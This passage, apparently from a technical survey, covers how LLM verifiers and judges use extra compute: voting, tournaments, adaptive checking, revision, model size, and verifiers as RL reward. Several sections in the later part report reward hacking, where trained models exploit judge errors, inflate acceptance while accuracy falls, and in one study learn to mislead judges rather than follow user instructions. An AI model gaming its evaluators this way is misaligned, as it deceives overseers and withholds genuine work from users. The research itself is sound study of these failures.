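| At least one correct solution | 91.5% | 83.1% |

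The weighted vote beat the plain vote by 7.9 points on AIME 2024 with almost no extra compute. Using the same scores to pick a single solution (best-of-N) did worse than a plain vote. Across models and tests, best-of-N trailed weighted voting by more than 10 points on average.

Dropping unpromising solutions early saves about 90% of the tokens needed to complete them all, but voting over fewer complete solutions would probably be more accurate for the same number of tokens. Starting with 128 solutions and halving their number every 300 tokens takes about 78,000 tokens per problem, enough for 13 complete solutions of roughly 6,000 tokens each. A vote over those 13 would probably score higher than the 67.0% and 49.0% in the table, given how far the vote over 128 is above a single solution. Early stopping is more useful where voting is impossible, but Zhuang and colleagues tested it only on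 mathematics with final answers.

Both methods tie the verifier closely to the solving model. The one-token version needs access to the model's internal computations and must be trained separately for each model, so customers using a model through a commercial interface cannot add it.

### Saving verdicts for promising answers

Another way to use less compute is to judge only some of the answers carefully. Mahdavi and colleagues begin with a knockout tournament, in which the model reads two proofs at a time and picks the better one. Finding a single winner among n proofs takes n − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. The system stops the tournament early and samples repeated verdicts on the remaining proofs.

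In the largest setup, a tournament narrows 256 proofs to 16, and each of those 16 receives 32 verdicts. The tournament takes 240 comparisons if it stops as soon as 16 proofs remain, and the verdicts take another 512 model calls, for a total of 752. Giving all 256 proofs 32 verdicts each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

One bad comparison can eliminate the best proof. Going from 256 proofs to 16 takes four rounds. If a correct proof wins each comparison with a wrong one 90% of the time, it survives four such rounds only 66% of the time. This matters most when only one proof is correct, since several correct proofs are unlikely to all lose.

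With GPT-OSS-120B as both solver and judge, the combined method answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly in all eight runs. On one hard problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it selected a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never produced one. However, Mahdavi and colleagues measured compute in calls, which differ greatly in length, so two methods with the same number of calls may use quite different amounts of compute. On 19 hard problems with numerical answers, this model's verdicts averaged about 32,500 tokens with the default prompt.

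A fixed split also spends too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study how to adjust the effort to each problem when a cheap score ranks the answers and an expensive check settles whether one is correct. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring an answer, and c the cost of checking it. Let h be the chance that an answer passes the check, given its score. If the system knows how h varies, the best policy is to check an answer only if h is above a threshold τ that satisfies

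c × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × g

where E is the average over randomly generated answers. The expected cost of finding a correct answer is then c/τ.

For example, suppose g is 1 and c is 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being correct, while the rest have a 1% chance. The threshold is then 0.25, so the system should check only the high-scoring answers, which would use 40 units of compute on average. Checking every answer would use about 186.

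In practice, the system doesn't know these chances. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADAP, that starts with a small budget, checks the highest-scoring answers, and roughly doubles the budget each round until an answer passes. Unchecked answers stay in the pool for later rounds. Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times the optimum if a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. They also prove that without some such assumption about the scores, no policy can stay within a fixed multiple of the optimum when checks take a lot of compute.

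In tests on 27 problems from a mathematics tournament and 83 programming problems, ADAP performed much better than its guarantee. With each check using ten times as much compute as an answer, ADAP solved every problem using three to four times as much compute as a split chosen with hindsight for each trial. Given the same average compute as ADAP, the best fixed split succeeded in 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88.0% of the programming trials.

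The success rate was 100% because the team kept only problems with at least one correct answer among the sampled candidates, and checked answers against the known solution or a full set of hidden tests. A model acting as the verifier would sometimes accept a wrong answer and end the search. On problems that the generator cannot solve, the search would either continue indefinitely or stop at a wrong answer. Adapting to difficulty may still save compute with a learned verifier, but the success rate would fall below 100%.

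### Why one very long response is expensive

Another option is to let the model write a single, much longer response. The cost formula understates the price of this, because standard attention compares each new token with all the tokens before it. A response of L tokens requires

1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 ≈ L²/2 comparisons

Splitting the same L tokens into k separate responses of equal length reduces this part of the work to

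k × (L/k)²/2 = L²/(2k)

The rest of the model's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total saving depends on the length at which attention starts to dominate. Suppose attention takes as much compute as everything else at the 50,000th token, and count the other work for one token as one unit. A single 100,000-token response then uses 200,000 units, while ten 10,000-token responses use 110,000 in total. A single 200,000-token response uses 600,000 units, three times as much as the 100,000-token response.

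This effect hardly matters for the 1,024-token solutions in Singhi and colleagues' main experiment, but it matters much more for programs that take 60,000 tokens to write. Models whose attention takes less compute, such as MiniMax-M1, gain less from splitting.

Splitting the budget also has a disadvantage. A model can build on everything it has written within one long response, but it starts each separate response without the earlier work unless the system passes some of it along.

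### Revising an answer

In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' system, each revision uses the reasoning from only one of eight verdicts. The model writes a program and then samples eight verdicts on it. Unless all eight accept the program, the system picks one of the negative verdicts at random and gives the model that verdict's reasoning together with the program. The model writes a new version, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds. The system can run up to 16 of these sequences, called threads, in parallel.

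If several programs tie for the most acceptances at the end, the system picks the one from the earliest round, because a mistaken objection can lead the model to break a correct program.

The researchers compared revision with independent answers on the same 456 contest problems as in their other experiments:

| Setup | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One response | about 60,000 | 0.34 |
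| Parallel answers, ranked by verdicts | about 160,000 | 0.45 |
| One thread with revision | about 160,000 | 0.49 |
| One thread with revision, at its plateau | about 500,000 | 0.55 |
| 16 threads with up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 0.61 |

At 160,000 tokens, revision solved about 18 more problems than parallel answers did, and it stayed ahead at every budget where both were tested. A likely reason is that revision uses each verdict's explanation of what is wrong as well as its final judgment, whereas ranking uses only the judgment.

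A single thread stops improving at around 500,000 tokens. If all eight verdicts accept a faulty program, the thread ends, and if the verifier misdiagnoses the fault, the next version may be no better. Another thread starts from a fresh attempt and may approach the problem differently. This is why adding threads still helped after revision levelled off, although the last six percentage points took about 15 times as many tokens.

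The full system's accuracy of 0.61 equals the underlying model's pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 independent programs is correct. Sixteen programs take about 1 million tokens, so a verifier that always recognised a correct program would reach the same accuracy with roughly a seventh of the full system's tokens and no revision.

The comparison may favour revision somewhat, because the model had practised writing, judging and revising in one cycle during RL. A version that learned to judge and to write in separate stages scored higher with a single response (0.38 against 0.34). The model trained on the full cycle caught up at about 2 million tokens per problem and finished slightly ahead (0.61 against 0.60).

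Revision also takes longer because each round has to wait for the previous one, while parallel answers can be generated at the same time. A user with plenty of hardware but little time may prefer parallel answers even though they solve fewer problems for the same number of tokens.

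## Whether larger models use extra tokens better

A compute budget can also go toward a larger model, but each token then takes more computation, so the same budget produces fewer tokens. Whether the larger model is the better choice depends partly on how much each model gains from extra tokens.

Larger models usually score higher on reasoning tasks, but this doesn't show that they use extra tokens better. A large model can outscore a small one at every token budget and still gain less when the budget rises.

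### Comparing two gains

Testing this takes four measurements, the accuracy of a smaller and a larger model at a low and a high budget:

gain = accuracy at the high budget − accuracy at the low budget

D = gain of the larger model − gain of the smaller model

If extra tokens raise the smaller model's score from 60% to 70% and the larger model's from 80% to 85%, the larger model scores higher both with and without them, but its gain is 5 points smaller (D = 5 − 10 = −5).

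The same two models can have a positive or a negative D, depending on the problem. In the earlier example based on Wachi and colleagues' theory, doubling the limit helped the weak model more than the strong one, with a D of −8.2. If the problem took both models eight times as long, the strong model would gain 12.4 points from the doubling and the weak one would still almost never succeed, so D would be +12.4. A study of easy problems and a study of hard ones can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

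Percentage points can also mislead when the models start far apart. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to plan trips using search tools. Every training run had a context limit of 30,000 tokens. With the same reward, RL raised the success rate from 6.9% to 33.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 12.2% to 47.0% for the 3-billion model, and from 19.7% to 62.8% for the 7-billion model.

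The gain grows with model size when measured in percentage points (26, 35 and 43), but is nearly the same for all three models in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), at 1.90, 1.85 and 1.93. The largest model gained the most points mainly because it started closest to 50%, where a given change in log-odds moves the percentage furthest. On knowledge questions outside the training task, the smallest model gained the most, at 12.8 points, while the middle model gained 0.9 and the largest lost 5.2.

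### Thirteen judges at two limits

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) fully compare size and token budget, running 13 judges from four model families with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Each judge received a question, a solution written by another model, and the reference answer, sometimes with a worked solution, and had to say whether the model's solution was correct. The solutions being judged came from two models and covered eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning, giving 64,824 judgments per judge at each limit.

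| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| LLaMA 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | −1.5 |
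| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 87.6% | −0.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% | −2.4 |

For the largest and smallest judge in each family, D is −25.5 points for LLaMA, −10.0 for Qwen3, −1.8 for Phi-4 and +3.2 for Qwen2.5. In the LLaMA and Qwen3 families, the gain falls with every increase in size. In both families, the smallest judge improved and the largest got worse, so D would also be negative if measured in log-odds.

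Splitting D by subject shows where the exception comes from. These figures average the datasets within each subject equally:

| Family | Mathematics | Science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (8B minus 1B) | −31.2 | −33.4 | −24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B minus 1.5B) | −12.4 | +16.7 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 (14B minus 0.6B) | −13.7 | +4.1 | −7.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B minus 3.8B) | −2.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, the smaller judge gained more from reasoning in every family. In the other subjects, the 7B Qwen2.5 judge gained more than the 1.5B one because its quick verdicts were unusually poor. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 7B judge was right 60.8% of the time with 10 tokens, against 78.4% for the 1.5B judge. With 8,192 tokens, both reached about 86%.

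LLaMA 1B's large gain is also less impressive than it looks. The two answering models solved 95.5% and 82.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, so a judge that accepted every solution would be right 89.0% of the time. With 10 tokens, LLaMA 1B was right only 31.5% of the time, so it must have rejected at least 65% of the correct solutions. With 8,192 tokens, it was right 74.9% of the time, which is still worse than accepting everything, and it accepted at least 72% of the correct solutions. Most of its improvement on this dataset therefore came from rejecting fewer correct solutions.

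The two limits also came with different prompts. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the long one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Laddha and colleagues scored verdicts by whether the solution's final answer was correct. A judge that rejected a solution for faulty reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the answer was right. Stronger judges are probably better at noticing such faults, which might explain some of their losses in mathematics. For the Qwen3 judges, the temperature also rose from 0 to 0.6. Laddha and colleagues give no average response lengths and tested nothing between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so it is unknown where returns diminish.

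Longer reasoning also changed how easily a prompt could sway the judges. Laddha and colleagues gave some of them six extra instructions, such as to be strict or lenient. For Phi-4-mini, the accuracy gap between the best and worst instruction grew from 1.1 points with quick verdicts to 11.7 with reasoning, but for the larger Phi-4 only from 0.6 to 1.4. Among the Qwen3 judges, by contrast, the gap shrank from 1.4 to 0.3 points for the 4B model and grew from 0.1 to 0.5 for the 14B model.

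The Phi-4 family also includes versions trained to reason at length before every answer. At 8,192 tokens, the 14B reasoning version scored 1.1 points higher than the ordinary Phi-4, while the 3.8B reasoning version scored 4.3 points lower than Phi-4-mini, so the change was 5.4 points more favorable for the larger model. This comparison varies the training rather than the token limit, and the training recipes may have differed between the two sizes. Still, it suggests that the negative D in the main experiment may not hold for models trained to use long reasoning.

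### Other pairs of sizes and budgets

The StartLux-Decision RL experiment described earlier has all four measurements, although it used length penalties instead of hard limits. Starting the penalty at 3,072 tokens instead of 2,048 raised the 4B judge's pair accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered the 9B judge's by 1.2, so D is −1.9, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

Sampling more verdicts can also help a smaller judge more than a larger one. In the video benchmark discussed earlier, going from one verdict to nine helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than the 72B version (D = −4.6). The larger judge had fewer errors to correct, and its remaining errors may have been more consistent across verdicts.

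### Experiments that vary only the size

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues reported that the first trained generative verifiers performed better with larger models and with more verdicts. They also found that generative verifiers gained more from size than score-only verifiers did, but this compares gains between types of verifier rather than between token budgets.

ProofVerifier offers clearer evidence that larger verifiers gain more from training. Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same proofs, then tested them on their own set of 238 proofs and on two outside collections of competition proofs, OPC and ProofBench:

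| Test | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test, before and after RL | 71.6% → 76.8% | 71.9% → 79.0% | 72.5% → 82.4% |
| Gain | +5.2 | +7.1 | +9.9 |
| OPC, before and after RL | 70.8% → 75.7% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% |
| Gain | +4.9 | +8.0 | +11.1 |
| ProofBench, before and after RL | 59.3% → 67.5% | 59.8% → 68.5% | 56.9% → 69.4% |
| Gain | +8.2 | +8.7 | +12.5 |

The gain grows with size on all three tests. Unlike the travel-planning models, these verifiers had similar accuracy across sizes before RL, so it makes little difference whether we measure the gain in points or log-odds. The 32B model seems to have had more ability to judge proofs than it showed at first, or it may have learned more from the same examples.

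All three models had a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, so the experiment can't show which size would gain most from a higher limit. The limit may not have mattered much, since Yang and colleagues report 112 million generated tokens for over 18,000 training examples, or roughly 6,200 per example. Each example had eight rollouts, so the average response was even shorter if the total includes all of them. They don't report response length by model size, so it is also unclear whether the 32B model reasoned for longer.

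For models that solve problems, Khatri and colleagues supply three of the four measurements. Besides the 8B model, they trained Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Scout uses 17 billion parameters per token and has 16 groups of parameters, called experts, to choose from. These are the fitted asymptotes:

| Model | 14k limit | 32k limit |
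|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 0.710 | not run |

If the effects of size and length added up, Scout would reach 0.745 with the longer limit. A higher result would mean that Scout gained more from the extra tokens than the 8B model did. But one more run might not settle the question, because an error margin of 0.02 on each asymptote could shift D by up to 0.08, more than twice the 8B model's gain from the longer limit.

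In these runs, using a larger model improved performance more than raising the length limit did, and did so sooner. Scout reached half of its eventual gain after 4,242 GPU-hours, compared with 11,272 for the 8B model with the longer limit. It also surpassed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. These figures exclude the compute used to create the larger model. Scout also differs from the 8B model in architecture and earlier training, so its lead is not due to size alone.

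### Difficult problems and strong answering models

A larger verifier helps more on some problems than on others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o. Each model tried to solve problems and judged the solutions of all the models, without seeing reference answers. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, knowledge and reasoning about text. The team measured a verifier's strength by how often it solved the problems itself, and its judgment by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected.

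On problems of medium difficulty, judgment improved almost in a straight line with solving ability, but on hard problems it levelled off. For mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem can therefore still miss mistakes in someone else's solution. Parameter count is only a rough guide to strength, since the newer 32B model solved more of the hard problems than the older 72B one.

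Wrong answers from strong models are especially hard to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers from both, and that the weaker model is right half the time and the stronger one 90% of the time. Keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 74% for the weaker model, but only from 90% to 91% for the stronger one.

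The verifier's overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. In the same example, the verifier judges 79% of the weaker model's answers correctly and 83% of the stronger model's, because most of the stronger model's answers are correct and easy to accept. This may also be why most judges in SLMJury scored higher on solutions from the better of the two answering models.

A stronger verifier adds little when the answering model is already strong, or when problems are very easy or very hard. In these cases, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Verification was more useful with weaker answering models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between a 9B and a 27B Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

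Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3 verifiers with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. They charted the results but did not calculate which size gained more. Both verifiers rejected more wrong answers as problems became easier, but only when they used long reasoning. Wrong answers from strong models remained harder to detect at both sizes. Extra tokens thus seem to help verifiers find errors mainly on problems they can handle.

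### Why size might matter

Small differences in accuracy per step compound over long reasoning. If a solution needs 200 correct steps, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time succeeds 13% of the time, and a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. With only 20 steps, the rates are 82% and 98%. If larger models are more accurate per step, they would make better use of a high token limit on problems that need many steps, but not on short ones.

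The support for this explanation is indirect, because the experiments in this section do not measure errors per step. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for simple faults in 98,782 wrong answers, such as contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger models had fewer of these faults. This is consistent with stronger models making fewer errors per step, but the analysis left out correct answers and did not account for the number of steps in each solution.

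Better recovery from errors would have the same effect on the final score. If 1% of steps go wrong and the model repairs nine out of ten, 0.1% remain wrong, and all 200 steps again end up correct 82% of the time. Recovery explains more directly why extra tokens help, since finding and redoing a faulty step takes tokens.

Laddha and colleagues ran a related test in which three copies of a judge criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy was lower than when the judge worked alone, by 2.6 points for LLaMA 1B and 1.9 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, but by only 0.7 or 0.8 for the larger Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 4B. The smallest judge, Qwen3 0.6B, also lost only 0.8 points, so size had no consistent effect. The test included no judge above 4 billion parameters, and answering criticism from copies differs from noticing a mistake in one's own reasoning.

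The evidence that knowledge matters is better. Verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers to hard problems and found that 39.1% contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own working. A verifier that solves more problems would make this error less often, and a higher token limit would give it more room to reach a correct solution.

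If a verifier cannot solve the problem, comparing solutions can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. More tokens won't help unless they change its solution. In SLMJury, by contrast, every judge had the reference answer, so larger judges could not benefit from being better at finding it. This may be one reason they gained so little from extra tokens.

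Larger models may also be better at finishing within the limit. Under the same limit, the truncation rate stayed below 1% for more than 90% of Scout's training, compared with below 5% for the 8B model. Khatri and colleagues suggest that larger models control their length better and respond more reliably to the software's signal to stop. In SLMJury, 4.7% of Qwen3 0.6B's responses at 8,192 tokens contained no readable verdict, while the Qwen3 judges with 4 billion parameters or more always gave one. But in StartLux-Decision, the 9B model left far more of its reasoning unfinished than the 4B model did.

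Finishing more often would give larger models an advantage under a fixed token limit, but it would tend to make D negative. Raising the limit helps most when a model often runs out of tokens, so smaller models would gain more from it.

Small models may also gain more because they need to write out steps to reach a verdict that a larger model can sometimes reach immediately. SLMJury had models judge solutions to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. With 10 tokens, Qwen3 4B judged 71.4% of the solutions correctly and the 14B version 93.2%. With 8,192 tokens, both reached about 94.6%. The 0.6B version improved only from 72.8% to 80.4%. The 4B version gained the most of the three, as it had plenty of room to improve and enough ability to use the extra tokens.

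Across all eight datasets, however, a quick verdict from the 14B judge was more accurate than a reasoned one from the 4B judge, at 89.5% against 87.8%. For a 1,000-token input, the 14B model uses about as much computation to read the input and write 10 tokens as the 4B model uses to read it and write 2,500. If the 4B judge wrote more than 2,500 tokens on average, the 14B judge was more accurate and used less computation.

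## Verifiers that reason longer as a source of training reward

The tests of verifiers so far have used fixed sets of answers or had the verifier choose among samples. Verifiers also supply the reward in RL when no program can check an answer. In the most detailed study of whether a more accurate verifier trains a better model, judges that reasoned were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but they usually trained lower-rated models.

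### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A verifier can become less reliable as the model it trains improves, because wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch, as discussed in the previous section. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this decline.

The kind of error matters too. Because GRPO compares rollouts with one another, the signal depends on

reward gap = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

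A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.75 between the two rates. Random errors shrink this gap and slow learning, but correct answers still earn more on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors do much less harm than errors a model can learn to trigger. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But in a controlled arithmetic test, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python" lowered final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

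Suppose judge A errs at random on 10% of answers, while judge B errs on 2%, always by accepting wrong answers that end with a confident summary. B is more accurate on fixed data. But if a model trained against B learns to end every response that way, B will give right and wrong answers the same reward, while A would still favour correct ones.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports judge hacking in small models trained on grade-school math problems. The judges answered Yes or No without reasoning and did not see the correct answer. When a 3B judge trained a 0.5B model, the share of answers it accepted on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7B judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended unchanged. A 1.5B model gained 5.4 points when the answer key supplied the reward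 but made no clear gain with any judge. The 0.5B model made no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judges alone do not explain its lack of progress.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning on short stories, which have no correct answer. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to pick the one with more votes. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 other pairs as training labels for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

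The smaller answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to name the better story immediately, while the smaller thinking judges reasoned first and were trained through GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict. On fixed pairs, the thinking judges matched the reference more often than the answer-only judges at every size. The 4B thinking judge matched it 83.2% of the time, up from 60.0% before training.

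Each judge then trained a separate model to write stories, using online direct preference optimization (DPO). The writer produces two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped. Otherwise, the update lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(β × (m₊ − m₋))

For each story, m is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the writer to its probability under a fixed reference copy. The plus sign marks the preferred story, σ is the logistic function, and β was 0.02. A wrong verdict swaps the two stories, so training pushes the writer in the opposite direction. The harm depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train quite different writers.

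Every 10 steps, the reference judge compared the writers' stories, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how far the answer-only judge's writer was ahead of the thinking judge's:

| Writer | Judge | Lead at peak | 95% interval | Lead over best five snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
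| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | +94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | +159 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | +243 |

Training with answer-only judges produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the rating difference lies entirely above zero. The average lead was 126 rating points at the peak, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and 107 points over the best five snapshots.

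Writers trained by thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from peak to finish, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison with a 4B writer and a 4B thinking judge, the reference rating fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the writer exploiting the judge's errors, but the ratings alone can't establish that.

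Training the judge longer did not always help either. A 4B thinking judge matched the reference on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the writer trained with the earlier version was better. Each writer was trained on 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000, and the test was not repeated, so it is unclear whether the difference would persist.

Larger judges helped more consistently. With a 4B writer, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so a judge much larger than the model it trains can be useful. With thinking judges, however, the peak fell from 1,507 at 8B to 1,451 at 14B. In a trend fitted across all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size is associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking ones.

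### How far to trust the reversal

The answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the thinking judges with RL, so the difference between them could come from the training method, the reasoning or both. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as a comparison of two practical pipelines.

The reference judge is also a problem. It is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the answer-only judges may share more of its quirks. A writer that exploits those quirks would then get a high rating without writing better stories. One sign of this is that, in the setting with a 4B writer and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best snapshot began with the same line.

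Raychev and colleagues therefore had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the best snapshots from two settings. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, 17 of 40 with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges. They call this inconclusive, since the 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%. But if the leads of 135 and 269 points had carried over, the answer-only side would have won about 60 of the 80. Much of the lead seems to depend on which judge does the rating, although the 235B judge also used different criteria and may have been noisier.

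Each setting also had only one training run per kind of judge, and the intervals do not cover variation between runs. The rating of one writer trained by an off-the-shelf thinking judge rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a jump as large as the average lead. Seven wins out of eight are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of any single gap is uncertain.

### The opposite result with a reasoning reference

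Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated models higher when they were trained with reasoning judges than with non-reasoning ones. The reference judge reasons before scoring a response from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges' scores as the reward for following general instructions. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

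This study also varied how long the judge reasoned, which makes it the closest test of the question here. The 8B judges learned from reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written at three effort settings. Agreement with the reference is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge's effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Models trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | severe exploitation |
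| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | better, but below high effort |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | highest reference scores |

Accuracy on fixed data and value as a reward rose together here, but agreement alone does not explain the result. A 14B judge without reasoning, given criteria written by the reference, reached 89.7 and still trained models that exploited it. An 8B reasoning judge trained by RL alone reached 86.0, and the models it trained also exploited it. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges also learned by RL alone, which may partly explain why they did poorly.

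The high scores did not reflect better responses, however. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the model had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what the user asked. It also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. Longer reasoning made the judge match the reference more closely, including its weaknesses.

In both studies, the models that the reference rated highest were trained with judges that worked like the reference. This would explain the studies' opposite results even if reasoning itself neither helps nor hurts. The effort comparison has the same weakness, because the reference used high effort and the high-effort judge was trained on that kind of reasoning. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples.

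Mathematics avoids this problem because known answers can replace the reference judge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model learned to exploit a fine-tuned 1.5B generative verifier that wrote out its reasoning. With a 3B verifier that only classifies answers, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true one throughout training. The verifiers also differed in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 27B judge that never generates text or sees the correct answer raised a 1.7B model's mathematics scores by 4 to 7 points in a single run. A useful reward therefore does not require written reasoning, at least when the judge is much larger than the model.

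### When a cheap verifier is enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* covers tasks in medicine, law and finance, where the verifier checks each response against a list of criteria. Three frontier models served as references, both for measuring the verifiers' agreement and for scoring the trained models. The table shows some of the results on hard medical questions. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the maximum:

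| Verifier used in training | F1 on fixed responses | Score of trained 8B model | Score of trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have the same F1 as verifiers, but training with Gemma doubled the score of the 8B model being trained, while training with Qwen3 8B halved it. The researchers could not determine why Qwen3 8B failed. Averaged across all three fields, models trained with Gemma 4 26B came within about 1 point of the best result. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the reference judges, mostly because its price per token is lower.

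The least accurate verifier left the smallest model worse than before training, but moderate verifier errors did little damage. This may be because a medical response has about 11 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict usually changes only part of its reward. In the story experiment, one wrong verdict can reverse the whole preference. All the verifiers ran at low reasoning effort, so the study supports using low-effort verifiers but does not test whether longer reasoning would have improved them.

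*LongR* gives the verifier an even smaller job. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, trained models to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages while reasoning. A correct answer earned 2 points and the right format 1. A frozen verifier added a reward for each quotation, averaged over the response:

reward = 1 − L(passage | question, document) / L(passage)

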